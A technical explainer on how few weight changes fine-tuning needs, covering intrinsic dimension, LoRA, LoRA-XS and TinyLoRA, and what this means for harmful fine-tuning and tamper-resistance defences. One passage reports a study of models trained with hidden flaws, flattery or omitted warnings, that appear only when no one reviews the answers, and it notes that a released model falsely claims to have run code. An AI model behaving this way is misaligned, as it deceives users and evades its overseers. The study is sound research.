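# How much a model's weights must change in fine-tuning, and what this means for fine-tuning attacks and defences

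## What does fine-tuning change in a model, and how is the size of the change measured?

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model that has already finished its main training. A law firm may fine-tune a model to make it better at contracts, and someone else may do it to make the model stop refusing harmful requests. In both cases, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which are numbers inside the model. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, says the leading models have over a trillion weights. Yet training just a few numbers can change what a model does. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 13 numbers raised the score of a model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on school maths problems.

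A "small" change in fine-tuning could mean one that trains few parameters, moves the weights in few independent directions, moves them a short distance, alters few of them, or takes few bytes to store. These measures are less closely related than one might guess.

### Weights and training

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most of the computation is multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are rectangular tables of weights. In a Transformer, the design of nearly all current language models, the matrices sit in a stack of similar blocks. Each block of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has six matrices (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026, *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*). Four (query, key, value and output) belong to the attention module, which carries information between positions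 in the text, and two belong to a feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has 32 blocks and a width of 4,096 (Llama Team, 2024, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*). Each token passes through the model as a list of 4,096 numbers, and a matrix that turns one such list into another has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns.

Training sets a model's weights by gradient descent. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and the gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Each training step shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In pre-training, the model is trained only to predict what comes next in a vast amount of text (15.6 trillion tokens for the largest Llama 3 model). All later training is called post-training,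 and most of it takes one of two forms.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people or other models supply example answers, and the model learns to reproduce them. For a prompt x and an example answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. Every token of the example counts, including those that have nothing to do with what the trainer cares about.

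In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers and a reward R(y) scores each one, for instance 1 if the final number is right and 0 if it isn't. The common "policy gradient" methods move the weights along

Σₜ ∇ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) · R(y)

averaged over many answers. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, so a step makes rewarded answers more likely, in proportion to the reward.

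Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, uses the same methods as other fine-tuning. Meta added its safety measures to Llama 3 during post-training, after the model had learned language and facts. So safety training also updates the weights, and nothing in ordinary fine-tuning stops later training from changing the same weights again.

### Five ways to measure an update

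Write W for a weight matrix before fine-tuning and W' for the same matrix afterwards. The update is ΔW = W' − W.

The number of free parameters is the number of values that training can adjust independently. In full fine-tuning, it equals D, the total number of weights. It can be far lower if training adjusts only a short list of numbers, which a rule fixed in advance expands into a change to the whole model. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) writes this as θ = θ₀ + P(v), where θ₀ holds the D original weights, v is a list of d trained numbers, and P is a fixed random map from d numbers to D. The smallest d that still reaches a set share of the full fine-tuning score is the task's intrinsic dimension. Even when d is tiny, all D weights may change, though not independently.

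The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. Suppose b is a nonzero column and a is a nonzero row, and the entry in row i and column j of a matrix is bᵢ × aⱼ. Every row is then a multiple of a, so the matrix has rank 1. It adds a multiple of b to the output, whose size depends only on the input's component along a. A sum of r such matrices has rank at most r.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, builds on this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave the original matrix untouched and train only two thin ones:

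W' = W + BA

If W has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, and A has r rows and n columns. The pair, called the adapter, has r(m + n) trainable numbers in place of mn. In practice, a constant factor multiplies BA. B starts at zero, so the model begins training unchanged. After training, one can add BA to W so that the model runs no slower than before. On GPT-3, whose matrices have a maximum possible rank of 12,288, Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. Thinking Machines calculated that rank-1 adapters on every weight matrix of Llama 3.1 8B have about 3 million numbers in total.

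The rank of an adapter is known in advance, because whoever sets up the training picks r. The rank of an unconstrained update is harder to measure, because a table of millions of slightly noisy numbers nearly always has full rank in the strict sense. Researchers therefore look at the singular values, which give the strength of each independent direction, but the result depends heavily on the formula they use to summarise them. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, fine-tuned a model of half a billion weights and counted the directions at least 1% as strong as the strongest. The count was 97% of full rank, against 99.6% for pure noise. The stable rank of the same update, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both numbers are right, because the update had a few strong directions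 and a long tail of weak ones. Altaf is a single independent researcher working with small models, but his warning about the choice of measure rests on how the formulas weigh a long tail, which doesn't change with model size.

The norm of ΔW measures how far the weights have moved. The usual version, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of ΔW. It is more informative as a fraction of the norm of W. In the middle layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a query matrix with norm 61.95. A rank-4 adapter made a change with norm 6.91, or 11% of the original. That is a typical change of about 0.0006 per weight, compared with a typical weight size of 0.005. A rank-64 adapter made a change with norm only 3.57. This is one matrix in one model, but it shows that a higher-rank change is not necessarily a larger one.

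Sparsity is the share of weights that the update leaves unchanged, so it depends on how small a difference counts as no change. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, define it as 1 − ‖θ¹ − θ⁰‖₀ / D, where ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, and they ignore differences of up to 10⁻⁵. *TopoTuner* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method, uses a threshold of 10⁻⁶. With that threshold, full fine-tuning on maths word problems changed 14.6% of the weights in an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model and 27.5% in a Llama 3.1 model of the same size.

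The number format can matter even more than the cut-off. Many models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. For a weight near 0.005, a step smaller than about 0.000015 is lost to rounding. In Altaf's first round of experiments, which stored weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights did not change. When he stored them in 32 bits, at most about one in 100,000 did not change. A sparsity figure is therefore hard to interpret without its cut-off and number format.

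The last measure is the number of bits needed to store the update. The 13 numbers in Morris and colleagues' update take 16 bits each, or 26 bytes in total. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues stored a 35-megabyte adapter instead of a 350-gigabyte copy of the model. These figures assume that the recipient already has the original weights and knows the rule that expands the stored numbers, including the seed for any random matrices.

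Counting bits also allows a comparison with the training data. Thinking Machines considered an RL run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 answers to each. If each answer is marked only right or wrong, the rewards carry at most 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in a rank-1 adapter for the model they used. This is a rough estimate of how much there is to learn from the rewards, and it doesn't show whether training will find a compact update that holds that information.

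### One matrix, four updates

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. Here are four ways to change it, assuming 16 bits for each stored number.

| Update | Free parameters | Rank | Entries that can change | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One column times one row | about 8,192 | 1 | 16,777,216 | 16 kilobytes |
| Diagonal only | 4,096 | up to 4,096 | 4,096 | 8 kilobytes |
| A fixed random matrix times one trained number | 1 | 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 2 bytes, plus the seed |
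| Every entry free | 16,777,216 | up to 4,096 | 16,777,216 | 34 megabytes |

The rank-1 update has the lowest possible rank but can change every weight in the matrix. The diagonal update leaves 99.98% of the entries unchanged, yet it has full rank as long as no diagonal entry is zero. Scaling a fixed random matrix by a single trained number gives an update that has full rank and changes every weight.

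The table omits the norm because it can take any value in all four rows. Multiplying an update by ten makes its norm ten times larger but leaves the other columns unchanged. Two updates with the same norm can also have quite different effects. If the rank-1 and diagonal updates both have norm 1, each with equal entries, the rank-1 update moves every weight by 0.00024, while the diagonal update moves 4,096 weights by 0.016. For any input of length 1, the diagonal update shifts the output by 1/64. The rank-1 update shifts it by 1 if the input is parallel to the update's rows, and by 0 if the input is at right angles to them. An update with a small norm can therefore still have a strong effect on a narrow class of inputs.

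A cap on one measure leaves the others unrestricted, which matters to anyone who wants to limit what fine-tuning can do. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns proofs that a fine-tuned model has stayed within agreed limits, therefore treats bounds on the norm, the rank and the number of changed entries as three separate conditions on ΔW.

### What would suffice, and what training produces

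Claims about small updates come from two kinds of experiment that are easily confused. In one, a researcher restricts the update in advance and checks whether the model still learns the task. When Hu and colleagues adapted the query and value matrices of GPT-3 to turn questions into database queries, accuracy was 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. This shows that a rank-1 update is enough for this task, though a smaller one might be too. Hu and colleagues don't expect a low rank to work for every task, and give the example of a task in a different language from the one used in pre-training.

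Or a researcher can let every weight move, and afterwards subtract the old weights from the new. Mukherjee and colleagues did this with released models. In a seven-billion-weight maths model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, RL had left 68.5% of the weights unchanged, and the update matrices had on average 99.4% of the highest possible rank, much like the diagonal in the example above. (They compared bf16 weights, so rounding may explain part of the sparsity.)

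A task can need only a rank-1 update even if ordinary training produces one near full rank, because gradient descent does not optimise for a compact update unless the training method requires it. An attacker can search for the smallest update that works, so the size of ordinary updates does not show how large an attack's update must be. A defender who caps update size must still allow changes large enough for legitimate fine-tuning.

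### Hosted models and open weights

Whether a defender can impose such a cap depends on who runs the training. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer sends data, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and keeps the weights. The customer controls the examples and perhaps a few settings. The provider can screen the data, choose the method, fix the rank, stop the run when the weights have moved too far, test the result, and refuse to serve it. LoRA suits hosted fine-tuning well because one server can hold the original model and many customers' adapters, as Thinking Machines notes.

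Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and train them however they like, with no limit on the rank or norm of the change. Meta released Llama 3 this way, in versions with up to 405 billion weights, under a licence and alongside Llama Guard 3, a separate model that checks inputs and outputs. The licence restricts users legally but not technically, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave out Llama Guard 3. The developer controls only what happens before release: which data to train on, whether to publish the weights, and whether to try special training so that later harmful fine-tuning either fails or ruins the model. Researchers call this last property tamper resistance.

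## How was the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning first measured?

Researchers measured intrinsic dimension on small image classifiers before language models. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) wanted to measure how hard a learning problem is, and they doubted that the number of weights in a network was a good measure. So they severely restricted how a network's weights could change and looked for how much freedom the weights needed before training started to work.

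### Training in a random subspace

Li and colleagues trained their networks in the restricted form described earlier,

θ = θ₀ + Pv

where only the d numbers in v can change. Here θ₀ holds random starting weights, v starts at zero, and P is a fixed random matrix whose columns all have length 1. The network can therefore reach only a d-dimensional slice of the full space of weights.

They repeated this with larger and larger d and plotted the score against d. They defined d90 as the smallest d that reached 90% of the score of a network trained in the ordinary way. They had also tried a threshold of 100%, but the result varied widely. It could be nearly as large as D when the ordinary network was very well tuned, and it could drop sharply when the restriction reduced overfitting and raised the score slightly.

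| Problem | Network | D | d90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| Handwritten digits | convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Digits with shuffled pixels | convolutional | 44,426 | 1,400 |
| Digits with random labels | fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Small photographs | convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
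| Large photographs (ImageNet) | convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The fully connected digit classifier needed 0.4% as many free numbers as it had weights. The shuffled digits are a good check that d90 picks up something real. Li and colleagues applied the same random rearrangement to the pixels of every image, which destroys the local patterns that a convolutional network relies on, and its d90 rose from 290 to 1,400. A fully connected network takes no account of which pixels are neighbours, and its d90 stayed at 750. With random labels there is no rule to learn, only 50,000 answers to memorise, and the network needed 3.8 free numbers per answer. (For this case they scored the network on its training data.)

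The ImageNet result shows that d90 isn't always small. With 500,000 free numbers, equal to 40% of the network's weight count, the network scored 34.3%. Ordinary training scored 55.5%, so the pass mark was about 50%. Each run took six or seven days on four graphics processors, and Li and colleagues never found how many free numbers were needed to reach the pass mark.

### Why a random slice can contain a solution

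Li and colleagues count dimensions to explain why this works even though the slice wasn't chosen to suit the task. Their toy problem has 1,000 adjustable numbers in ten groups of a hundred. The first group must add up to 1, the second to 2, and so on. These are ten equations in 1,000 unknowns, so the solutions form a flat set with 990 dimensions. Replacing the 1,000 numbers with θ₀ + Pv leaves ten equations but only d unknowns. Because P is random, a solution almost always exists when d is at least ten and almost never when d is smaller.

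In general, a random d-dimensional slice meets a flat solution set of dimension s once

d + s ≥ D

The same thing happens in an ordinary room. A random line and a random plane will meet if both extend far enough (1 + 2 = 3), while two random lines nearly always miss (1 + 1 < 3). So a small intrinsic dimension means that the set of solutions is enormous. If the argument holds for the fully connected digit classifier, its good settings form a set with about 198,460 dimensions. (The argument also bears on defences that confine a customer's fine-tuning to a subspace, because the subspace may still meet the set of harmful weights.)

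Solution sets in real networks are curved, and Li and colleagues say that the slice might therefore miss them. In *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Araya, Kutyniok and colleagues (2026) proved the counting rule for flat sets and found that it fails for bounded sets if the slice must hit the solutions with probability exactly 1. Under that requirement, any bounded solution set has intrinsic dimension D, however large the set is, because a lower-dimensional slice always has some chance of missing it. The practical method avoids this problem by accepting weights that are good enough.

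Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, replaced s with a quantity that suits curved sets. Imagine standing at the starting weights and looking out at every setting whose loss is below some target. Project those settings onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point. The Gaussian width w of the projection is, roughly, how far it extends in a random direction. The slice is then likely to hit the target when d + w² is at least D. (The guarantee is exact only for projections of a convex shape.)

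Unlike the flat-set argument, this accounts for where training starts. A target looks bigger from close by, so a better starting point should lower the d needed, while a stricter target should raise it because the target is smaller. Larsen and colleagues found both effects in image networks with up to about 270,000 weights. Giving a network as few as 4 to 16 steps of ordinary training before restricting it to a random slice reduced the dimension it needed for high accuracy.

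The required d depends on the direction to the minimum as well as the distance. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, analysed a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others. Two problems can have the same bowl and the same distance to the bottom but need a different d, because the way down runs along a steep direction in one and a flat direction in the other. Their formula matched the measured crossing points better than approximations that ignored direction. But in full training runs, the crossing point also moved with the training procedure, which no property of the bowl can explain.

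### Moving the method to language models

Pre-training gives a far better starting point than 16 steps of training, so one would expect fine-tuning to have a low intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this in 2020 by using a pre-trained model's weights as θ₀. They mainly studied the language models BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), which both came in "Base" and "Large" sizes.

The matrix P was now too big to store. RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so with d = 1,000 the matrix has 355 billion entries, which take up 1.42 terabytes at four bytes each.

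They avoided writing out P in full by using the Fastfood transform, which Li and colleagues had already used for ImageNet. The transform flips the signs of randomly chosen entries in the short list v, then mixes the entries by a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions (a Hadamard transform), so that each new entry depends on all the old ones. It then shuffles the entries, multiplies each by its own random number, and mixes them again. Several such blocks, each with fresh random choices, give a list as long as the model needs. The result is close to what a dense random matrix would give, but the computer has to store only the flips, the shuffles and the multipliers. For a network with 60 million weights and d at 1% of that, Li and colleagues timed one training pass through the projection at 0.8 seconds and estimated that a dense matrix would take over an hour.

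Aghajanyan and colleagues also made a layer-aware version. The plain method treats the whole model as one long list of weights, although some layers may matter more to a task than others. The layer-aware version gives each layer i a trained multiplier λᵢ:

θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ P(v)ᵢ

In a model with m layers, m of the d free numbers are the multipliers and the remaining d − m make up v.

They measured d90 on two yes-or-no tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training examples, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP asks the same about pairs of questions and has about 363,000 examples. For every model and task, they did 100 training runs with d between 10 and 10,000, and tried four learning rates for each run. The subspace also included the new output layer that produces the yes or no, so no parameters were trained outside it.

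| Model | MRPC, layer-aware | MRPC, plain | QQP, layer-aware | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 1,861 | 8,030 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 2,493 | 1,200 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 1,000 | 896 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 322 | 774 | 774 |

The best-known result is for RoBERTa-Large on MRPC, where training 207 parameters, less than a kilobyte of data, was enough to reach the threshold. QQP has about a hundred times as much training data as MRPC, but RoBERTa-Large needed fewer than four times as many parameters for it, and RoBERTa-Base needed no more than it did for MRPC.

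The table's four-digit values are less precise than they look. Most neighbouring values (896, 1,037, 1,200, 1,389, 1,608, 1,861) are about 16% apart, apparently because the method could only produce values of d with that spacing. For BERT-Base, the layer-aware version's advantage is only one such step on each task.

### The two trends

Aghajanyan and colleagues drew two broader conclusions: d90 falls as pre-training goes on, and it is lower in larger models.

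To study the effect of pre-training, they trained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and saved a copy every 10,000. They fine-tuned each copy on six tasks and searched for d90 between 100 and 4 million, setting the threshold relative to that copy's own full fine-tuning score. They excluded copies that did no better than guessing after full fine-tuning, or on which subspace training was unstable. The d90 of the tasks fell steadily as pre-training progressed. Judging whether a review is positive, an easy task, had a lower d90 throughout than ANLI, a set of reasoning questions designed to be difficult. Pre-training never used any of the six datasets, so whatever lowered d90 was a by-product of learning to predict text. The comparison is clean because the copies differ only in the amount of pre-training, but it comes from a single run of one small model.

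The evidence that larger models have a lower d90 is weaker. Ideally, the same kind of model would be pre-trained at many sizes, but Aghajanyan and colleagues say they lacked the resources to do this. They instead measured d90 on MRPC for existing models from eight families. Larger models generally had a lower d90, and other datasets gave the same trend. But these models also differed in their training data and methods, which can matter more than size. In the paper's own table, RoBERTa-Base has a lower d90 than BERT-Large on both tasks, although it is much smaller. With the plain method, BERT-Large also has a higher d90 on MRPC than BERT-Base (2,493 against 1,861).

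Network size alone had little effect on d90 in the earlier image experiments. Li and colleagues trained 20 fully connected networks on the digits, and although the largest had 24 times as many weights as the smallest, d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33. In networks trained from scratch, extra weights mostly made the solutions more redundant. If larger language models do need fewer free numbers, the most likely reason is that they benefit more from pre-training.

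### What a d90 of 207 certifies

A successful run shows that d numbers are enough, but a run might fail even if d numbers would have been enough with a different random draw, learning rate or kind of projection. Aghajanyan and colleagues therefore call their figures upper bounds and think the true values are probably much lower.

How much lower depends on which projections are allowed. If the only column of P is the direction from the original weights to those of a fully fine-tuned model, training one number is enough to reproduce that model exactly, and every task has an intrinsic dimension of 1. The measure is therefore meaningful only if P is chosen without knowing the fine-tuned weights. Many choices lie between a random P and this perfectly informed one. *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces* (2023) replaces the random subspace with one fitted to the task and reports scores close to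 full fine-tuning, though the results were unstable until the method averaged over 16 different starting points.

The pass mark can be lenient because it includes accuracy that a model could get by constant guessing. Aghajanyan and colleagues give the example of a model that reaches 85% accuracy with full fine-tuning, which makes the pass mark 0.9 × 85%, or 76.5%. In MRPC, about two-thirds of the sentence pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answers "yes" scores about 67%. If the 85% were a score on MRPC, full fine-tuning would have gained about 18 percentage points over constant guessing, and a model could pass with about 9.5 points, just over half that gain.

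More generally, if full fine-tuning scores F and constant guessing scores g, the pass mark requires this share of the gain:

(0.9F − g) / (F − g)

If constant guessing scores 67%, a model that reaches 90% of the full fine-tuning score has made 53% of the possible gain over guessing when the full score is 85%, and 62% when it is 91%. When the full score is 74%, constant guessing meets the 90% threshold by itself. The threshold was fairly harmless in digit recognition, where it came from. Guessing among ten digits scores about 10%, so a network that reaches 90% of a near-perfect score has made nearly 90% of the possible gain. Meeting the same threshold shows much less on a yes-or-no task where one answer is much more common. RoBERTa-Large reached 90% of its full MRPC score with 207 trained numbers, which is a weaker claim than reaching 90% of the gain from fine-tuning.

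The problem is worse for models that already do well before fine-tuning. In one set of tests by Morris and colleagues, a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion weights scored 88.2% on school maths problems before fine-tuning and 91.7% after full RL. (The 76% starting score quoted earlier for this model comes from a different test set-up.) Ninety per cent of 91.7% is 82.5%, which the model exceeds without any training, so d90 would be zero. Morris and colleagues also report the share of the improvement that a small update recovers, which is more useful here.

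Even with a fair starting point, the measured dimension can depend heavily on the target score. Li and colleagues trained a more modern image network, a ResNet with 280,000 weights, on the small photographs. It needed 1,000 to 2,000 free numbers to reach 90% of the older convolutional network's score, and 20,000 to 50,000 to reach 90% of its own. They also found that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, generally gave a higher d90 than plain gradient descent, because it improved the fully trained network's score and so raised the target.

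This criticism does not explain why d90 fell with more pre-training and in larger models. More pre-training raised scores after fine-tuning, and therefore the pass mark, which should have raised d90. The same is true of larger models to the extent that they score higher. The criticism therefore applies much less to comparing models by d90 than to reading 207 as the size of a task.

### Newer evidence on the trends

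Later evidence on the trend with size is mixed. Morris and colleagues find that larger models need smaller updates to reach 95% of their peak, though they limit this claim to RL on maths. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, compared two Gemma 3 models, with one and four billion weights, on school maths problems. They kept the problems the same and varied the worked solutions that the models learned to imitate. They used LoRA adapters of many sizes instead of a random projection, and looked for the smallest adapter that reached a set accuracy.

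The larger model needed fewer parameters than the smaller one with only 5 of the 14 solution formats. The number fell from 7.3 million to 2.1 million with ordinary step-by-step solutions, but rose from 119 million to 5.2 billion with answers alone. The last figure exceeds the model's own weight count, which is possible because a full-rank adapter holds more numbers than the matrices it modifies. Prasad and colleagues conclude that larger models compress good reasoning better and poor reasoning worse. The comparison isn't quite fair to the larger model, which had to reach 63.0% accuracy on its training problems while the smaller one had to reach only 24.3%. I wouldn't expect this to account for the 44-fold increase, but it could easily reverse the small differences between the models.

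The ranking of formats within one model is more robust. In the four-billion-weight model, formats that needed fewer parameters also gave better test accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.93. This correlation barely changed when Prasad and colleagues lowered the target from 90% to 70% of the reference score. This fits the view that intrinsic dimension is more reliable for comparisons than as an absolute number.

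The link with earlier training has better support. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, by Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in effect tested this link. They trained five versions of Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, to have a hidden flaw, such as flattering the user or leaving out warnings, that appeared only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Five control versions lacked the flaw. They then fine-tuned all ten on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, but let only a random 5% of the parameters change. In all five pairs, the version that already had the flaw showed more of it afterwards than its control. The gap closed when too many parameters could change, and with too few neither version learned anything.

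The same pattern appeared in a released model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. Training 5% of an adapter's parameters brought out this behaviour at 64% of the level reached by training the whole adapter. The figure was zero for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which an extensive search had found in the model. These runs lasted only 100 steps by default, so they measure how quickly a model learns as well as how many parameters it needs. But the models in each of the five pairs have the same size and design, so the main objection to comparing BERT with RoBERTa doesn't apply.

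Other recent work follows related quantities through pre-training. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) trains a simple classifier on compressed internal representations from copies of the Pythia language models saved during pre-training. With small datasets, copies with more pre-training did best under stronger compression, but with larger datasets less compression was always better. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) reports that a statistic describing how unevenly dimension is spread across layers fell 53% from its peak during OLMo-2-7B's pre-training, and changed by at most 10% in the post-trained models it examined. Neither quantity counts the free parameters that fine-tuning needs, and a low d90 doesn't imply that the model itself is simple. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) calls the relation between d90 and the model's simplicity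 unclear. Random-subspace training is also used for mathematical guarantees about performance on new data, which *From Low Intrinsic Dimensionality to Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds in Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2025) extends to models that learn several tasks together.

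## How few trained parameters are enough in large language models?

RoBERTa-Large is small by current standards. For larger models, researchers looking for the smallest sufficient update have moved from random subspaces of all the model's parameters to adapters. LoRA trains millions of parameters in a large model, while its successor LoRA-XS can train a few hundred and TinyLoRA can train just one.

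### Why LoRA stops at a few million

Hu and colleagues' original LoRA adapters for GPT-3 worked almost as well at rank 1 as at rank 64 on database queries. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, LoRA also matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of GPT-3 with 37.7 million trained parameters, about one for every 4,600 weights. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

Even a rank-1 update needs one full column and one full row for each matrix, which adds up to the 3 million numbers mentioned earlier for Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-3, it needs 24,576 numbers per matrix, or 4.7 million for the query and value matrices of all 96 blocks. This minimum grows with the model's width, even if the task gets no harder. Training fewer numbers requires fixing the columns and rows in advance and training something smaller.

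### LoRA-XS

The method that Bałazy, Banaei and colleagues (2024) propose in *LoRA-XS* takes the fixed parts from the model's own weights. Any matrix can be written as

W = UΣVᵀ

which is its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are directions in the input, the columns of U are directions in the output, and the diagonal matrix Σ holds the singular values. To multiply an input by W, one measures how far the input points along each direction in V, multiplies by the matching singular value, and sends the result out along the matching direction in U. LoRA-XS keeps only the r strongest directions and puts a small trained matrix R between them:

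W' = W + UᵣΣᵣRVᵣᵀ

R has r rows and r columns, so LoRA-XS trains r² numbers for each weight matrix, however wide the model is. Each Llama 3 block has seven weight matrices (three in the feed-forward network, compared with two in GPT-3's), so the 8B model has 224 matrices across its 32 blocks. LoRA-XS therefore trains 224 numbers at rank 1 and about 229,000 at rank 32.

Bałazy and colleagues argue that the best directions to hold fixed would be the strongest singular directions of the fine-tuning run's average gradient, if that gradient were known. They treat the pre-trained weights as roughly a sum of past gradients, so if fine-tuning resembles pre-training, the strongest singular directions of W should be close to the best choice. That treatment of the weights is loose, and the conclusion fails for a task unlike anything in pre-training.

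The choice of directions has a fairly small effect. With r = 4 on RoBERTa-Large, directions taken from W beat random ones by 1.6 to 2.1 points on three language tasks and tied on a fourth, which involved judging whether a review is positive. This fits the earlier finding that even a random slice usually contains a good solution.

The method starts to struggle on maths. Bałazy and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on 100,000 worked solutions and tested it on GSM8K (the school maths problems from earlier sections) and MATH (harder competition problems). The scores for full fine-tuning and LoRA come from earlier work by others.

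| Method | Trained numbers | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.2 billion | 67.0% | 18.6% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 168 million | 67.7% | 19.7% |
| LoRA-XS, rank 64 | 920,000 | 68.0% | 17.9% |
| LoRA-XS, rank 32 | 230,000 | 63.2% | 15.9% |
| LoRA-XS, rank 16 | 57,000 | 57.9% | 14.4% |

Training about a million parameters worked nearly as well as training 168 million, but the score dropped quickly with fewer than a million. Scores fell less for RoBERTa-Large on six simpler language tasks, where it averaged 88.0 with 24,600 trained parameters and 84.3 with 1,500, against 88.2 for full fine-tuning. However, these counts exclude the output layer, and for three of the tasks training began from weights already fine-tuned on a related task. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning.

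### TinyLoRA

LoRA-XS needs at least one number per matrix, which comes to 560 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 3. Morris and colleagues removed this limit in TinyLoRA with two changes. They replaced R with a weighted sum of fixed random matrices,

W' = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

where each Pᵢ is a random r × r matrix and only the u weights v₁ to vᵤ are trained. They also let several matrices share the same v. If a model has n blocks with m matrices each, and groups of g matrices share their numbers, the total is

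u × n × m / g

rounded up. When every matrix shares one list, only u numbers remain, and u can be 1.

The figure of 13 trained parameters probably comes from sharing each parameter across up to 16 weight matrices. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B has 28 blocks of seven matrices, or 196 in all, and 196 divided by 16 is 12.25, which rounds up to 13. Each parameter then scales a preset change to the matrices that share it. Training can therefore change all 196 matrices, but only along 13 directions that were fixed before it began.

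Morris and colleagues tested how best to use a small number of trained parameters. Fixing two singular directions per matrix worked slightly better than fixing one, but fixing more than two made the results worse. Giving each small group of matrices a single number worked better than sharing a longer list of numbers across more matrices. Sharing between matrices at a similar depth also worked better than sharing between matrices of the same type. Storing the numbers in 32 bits gave better results than 16 bits, even for the same total number of bytes, so the 26-byte update may not be the best possible at that size.

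An update of thirteen 16-bit numbers has at most 2²⁰⁸ possible values, which leaves little room to memorise training problems. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's formula because the paper's guarantees about performance on new problems get tighter as the update gets more compressed.

### The results on maths

Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models that had already learned to follow instructions ("Instruct" models). Their RL method was GRPO, in which the model writes several answers to each problem and each answer is rewarded according to how it compares with the average of its group. One set of runs used the 7,500 training problems of GSM8K. Another used 8,523 of the hardest training problems in a maths collection and tested the model on six benchmarks. For every adapter size, they tried seven learning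 rates and reported the best one, averaged over three random seeds. (Picking the best of seven may flatter all the scores slightly.)

Before RL or SFT, the 7B model scored 76% on GSM8K. Training one parameter with RL raised this by about 4 points, training 13 raised it to 91%, and training 120 raised it to 95%. SFT reached 83% with 13 parameters and only 84% with 120, and it worked best with at least a million. This matches the drop in the Mistral results above, which also came from SFT. Morris and colleagues attribute the gap between the two methods to RL's cleaner training signal.

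The scores below for the harder runs are averages over the six benchmarks. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of full fine-tuning's improvement that each update recovers.

| Model | Trained numbers | Average score | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0 | 40.3 | 0% |
| | 13 | 50.1 | 66% |
| | 196 | 53.2 | 87% |
| | 392 | 54.4 | 95% |
| | all 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 100% |
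| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 0 | 32.7 | 0% |
| | 16 | 37.1 | 29% |
| | 252 | 45.0 | 80% |
| | 504 | 46.1 | 88% |
| | all 3.1 billion | 48.0 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0 | 37.2 | 0% |
| | 196 | 43.7 | 29% |
| | 392 | 52.8 | 70% |
| | 100,352 | 55.0 | 80% |
| | all 7.6 billion | 59.5 | 100% |

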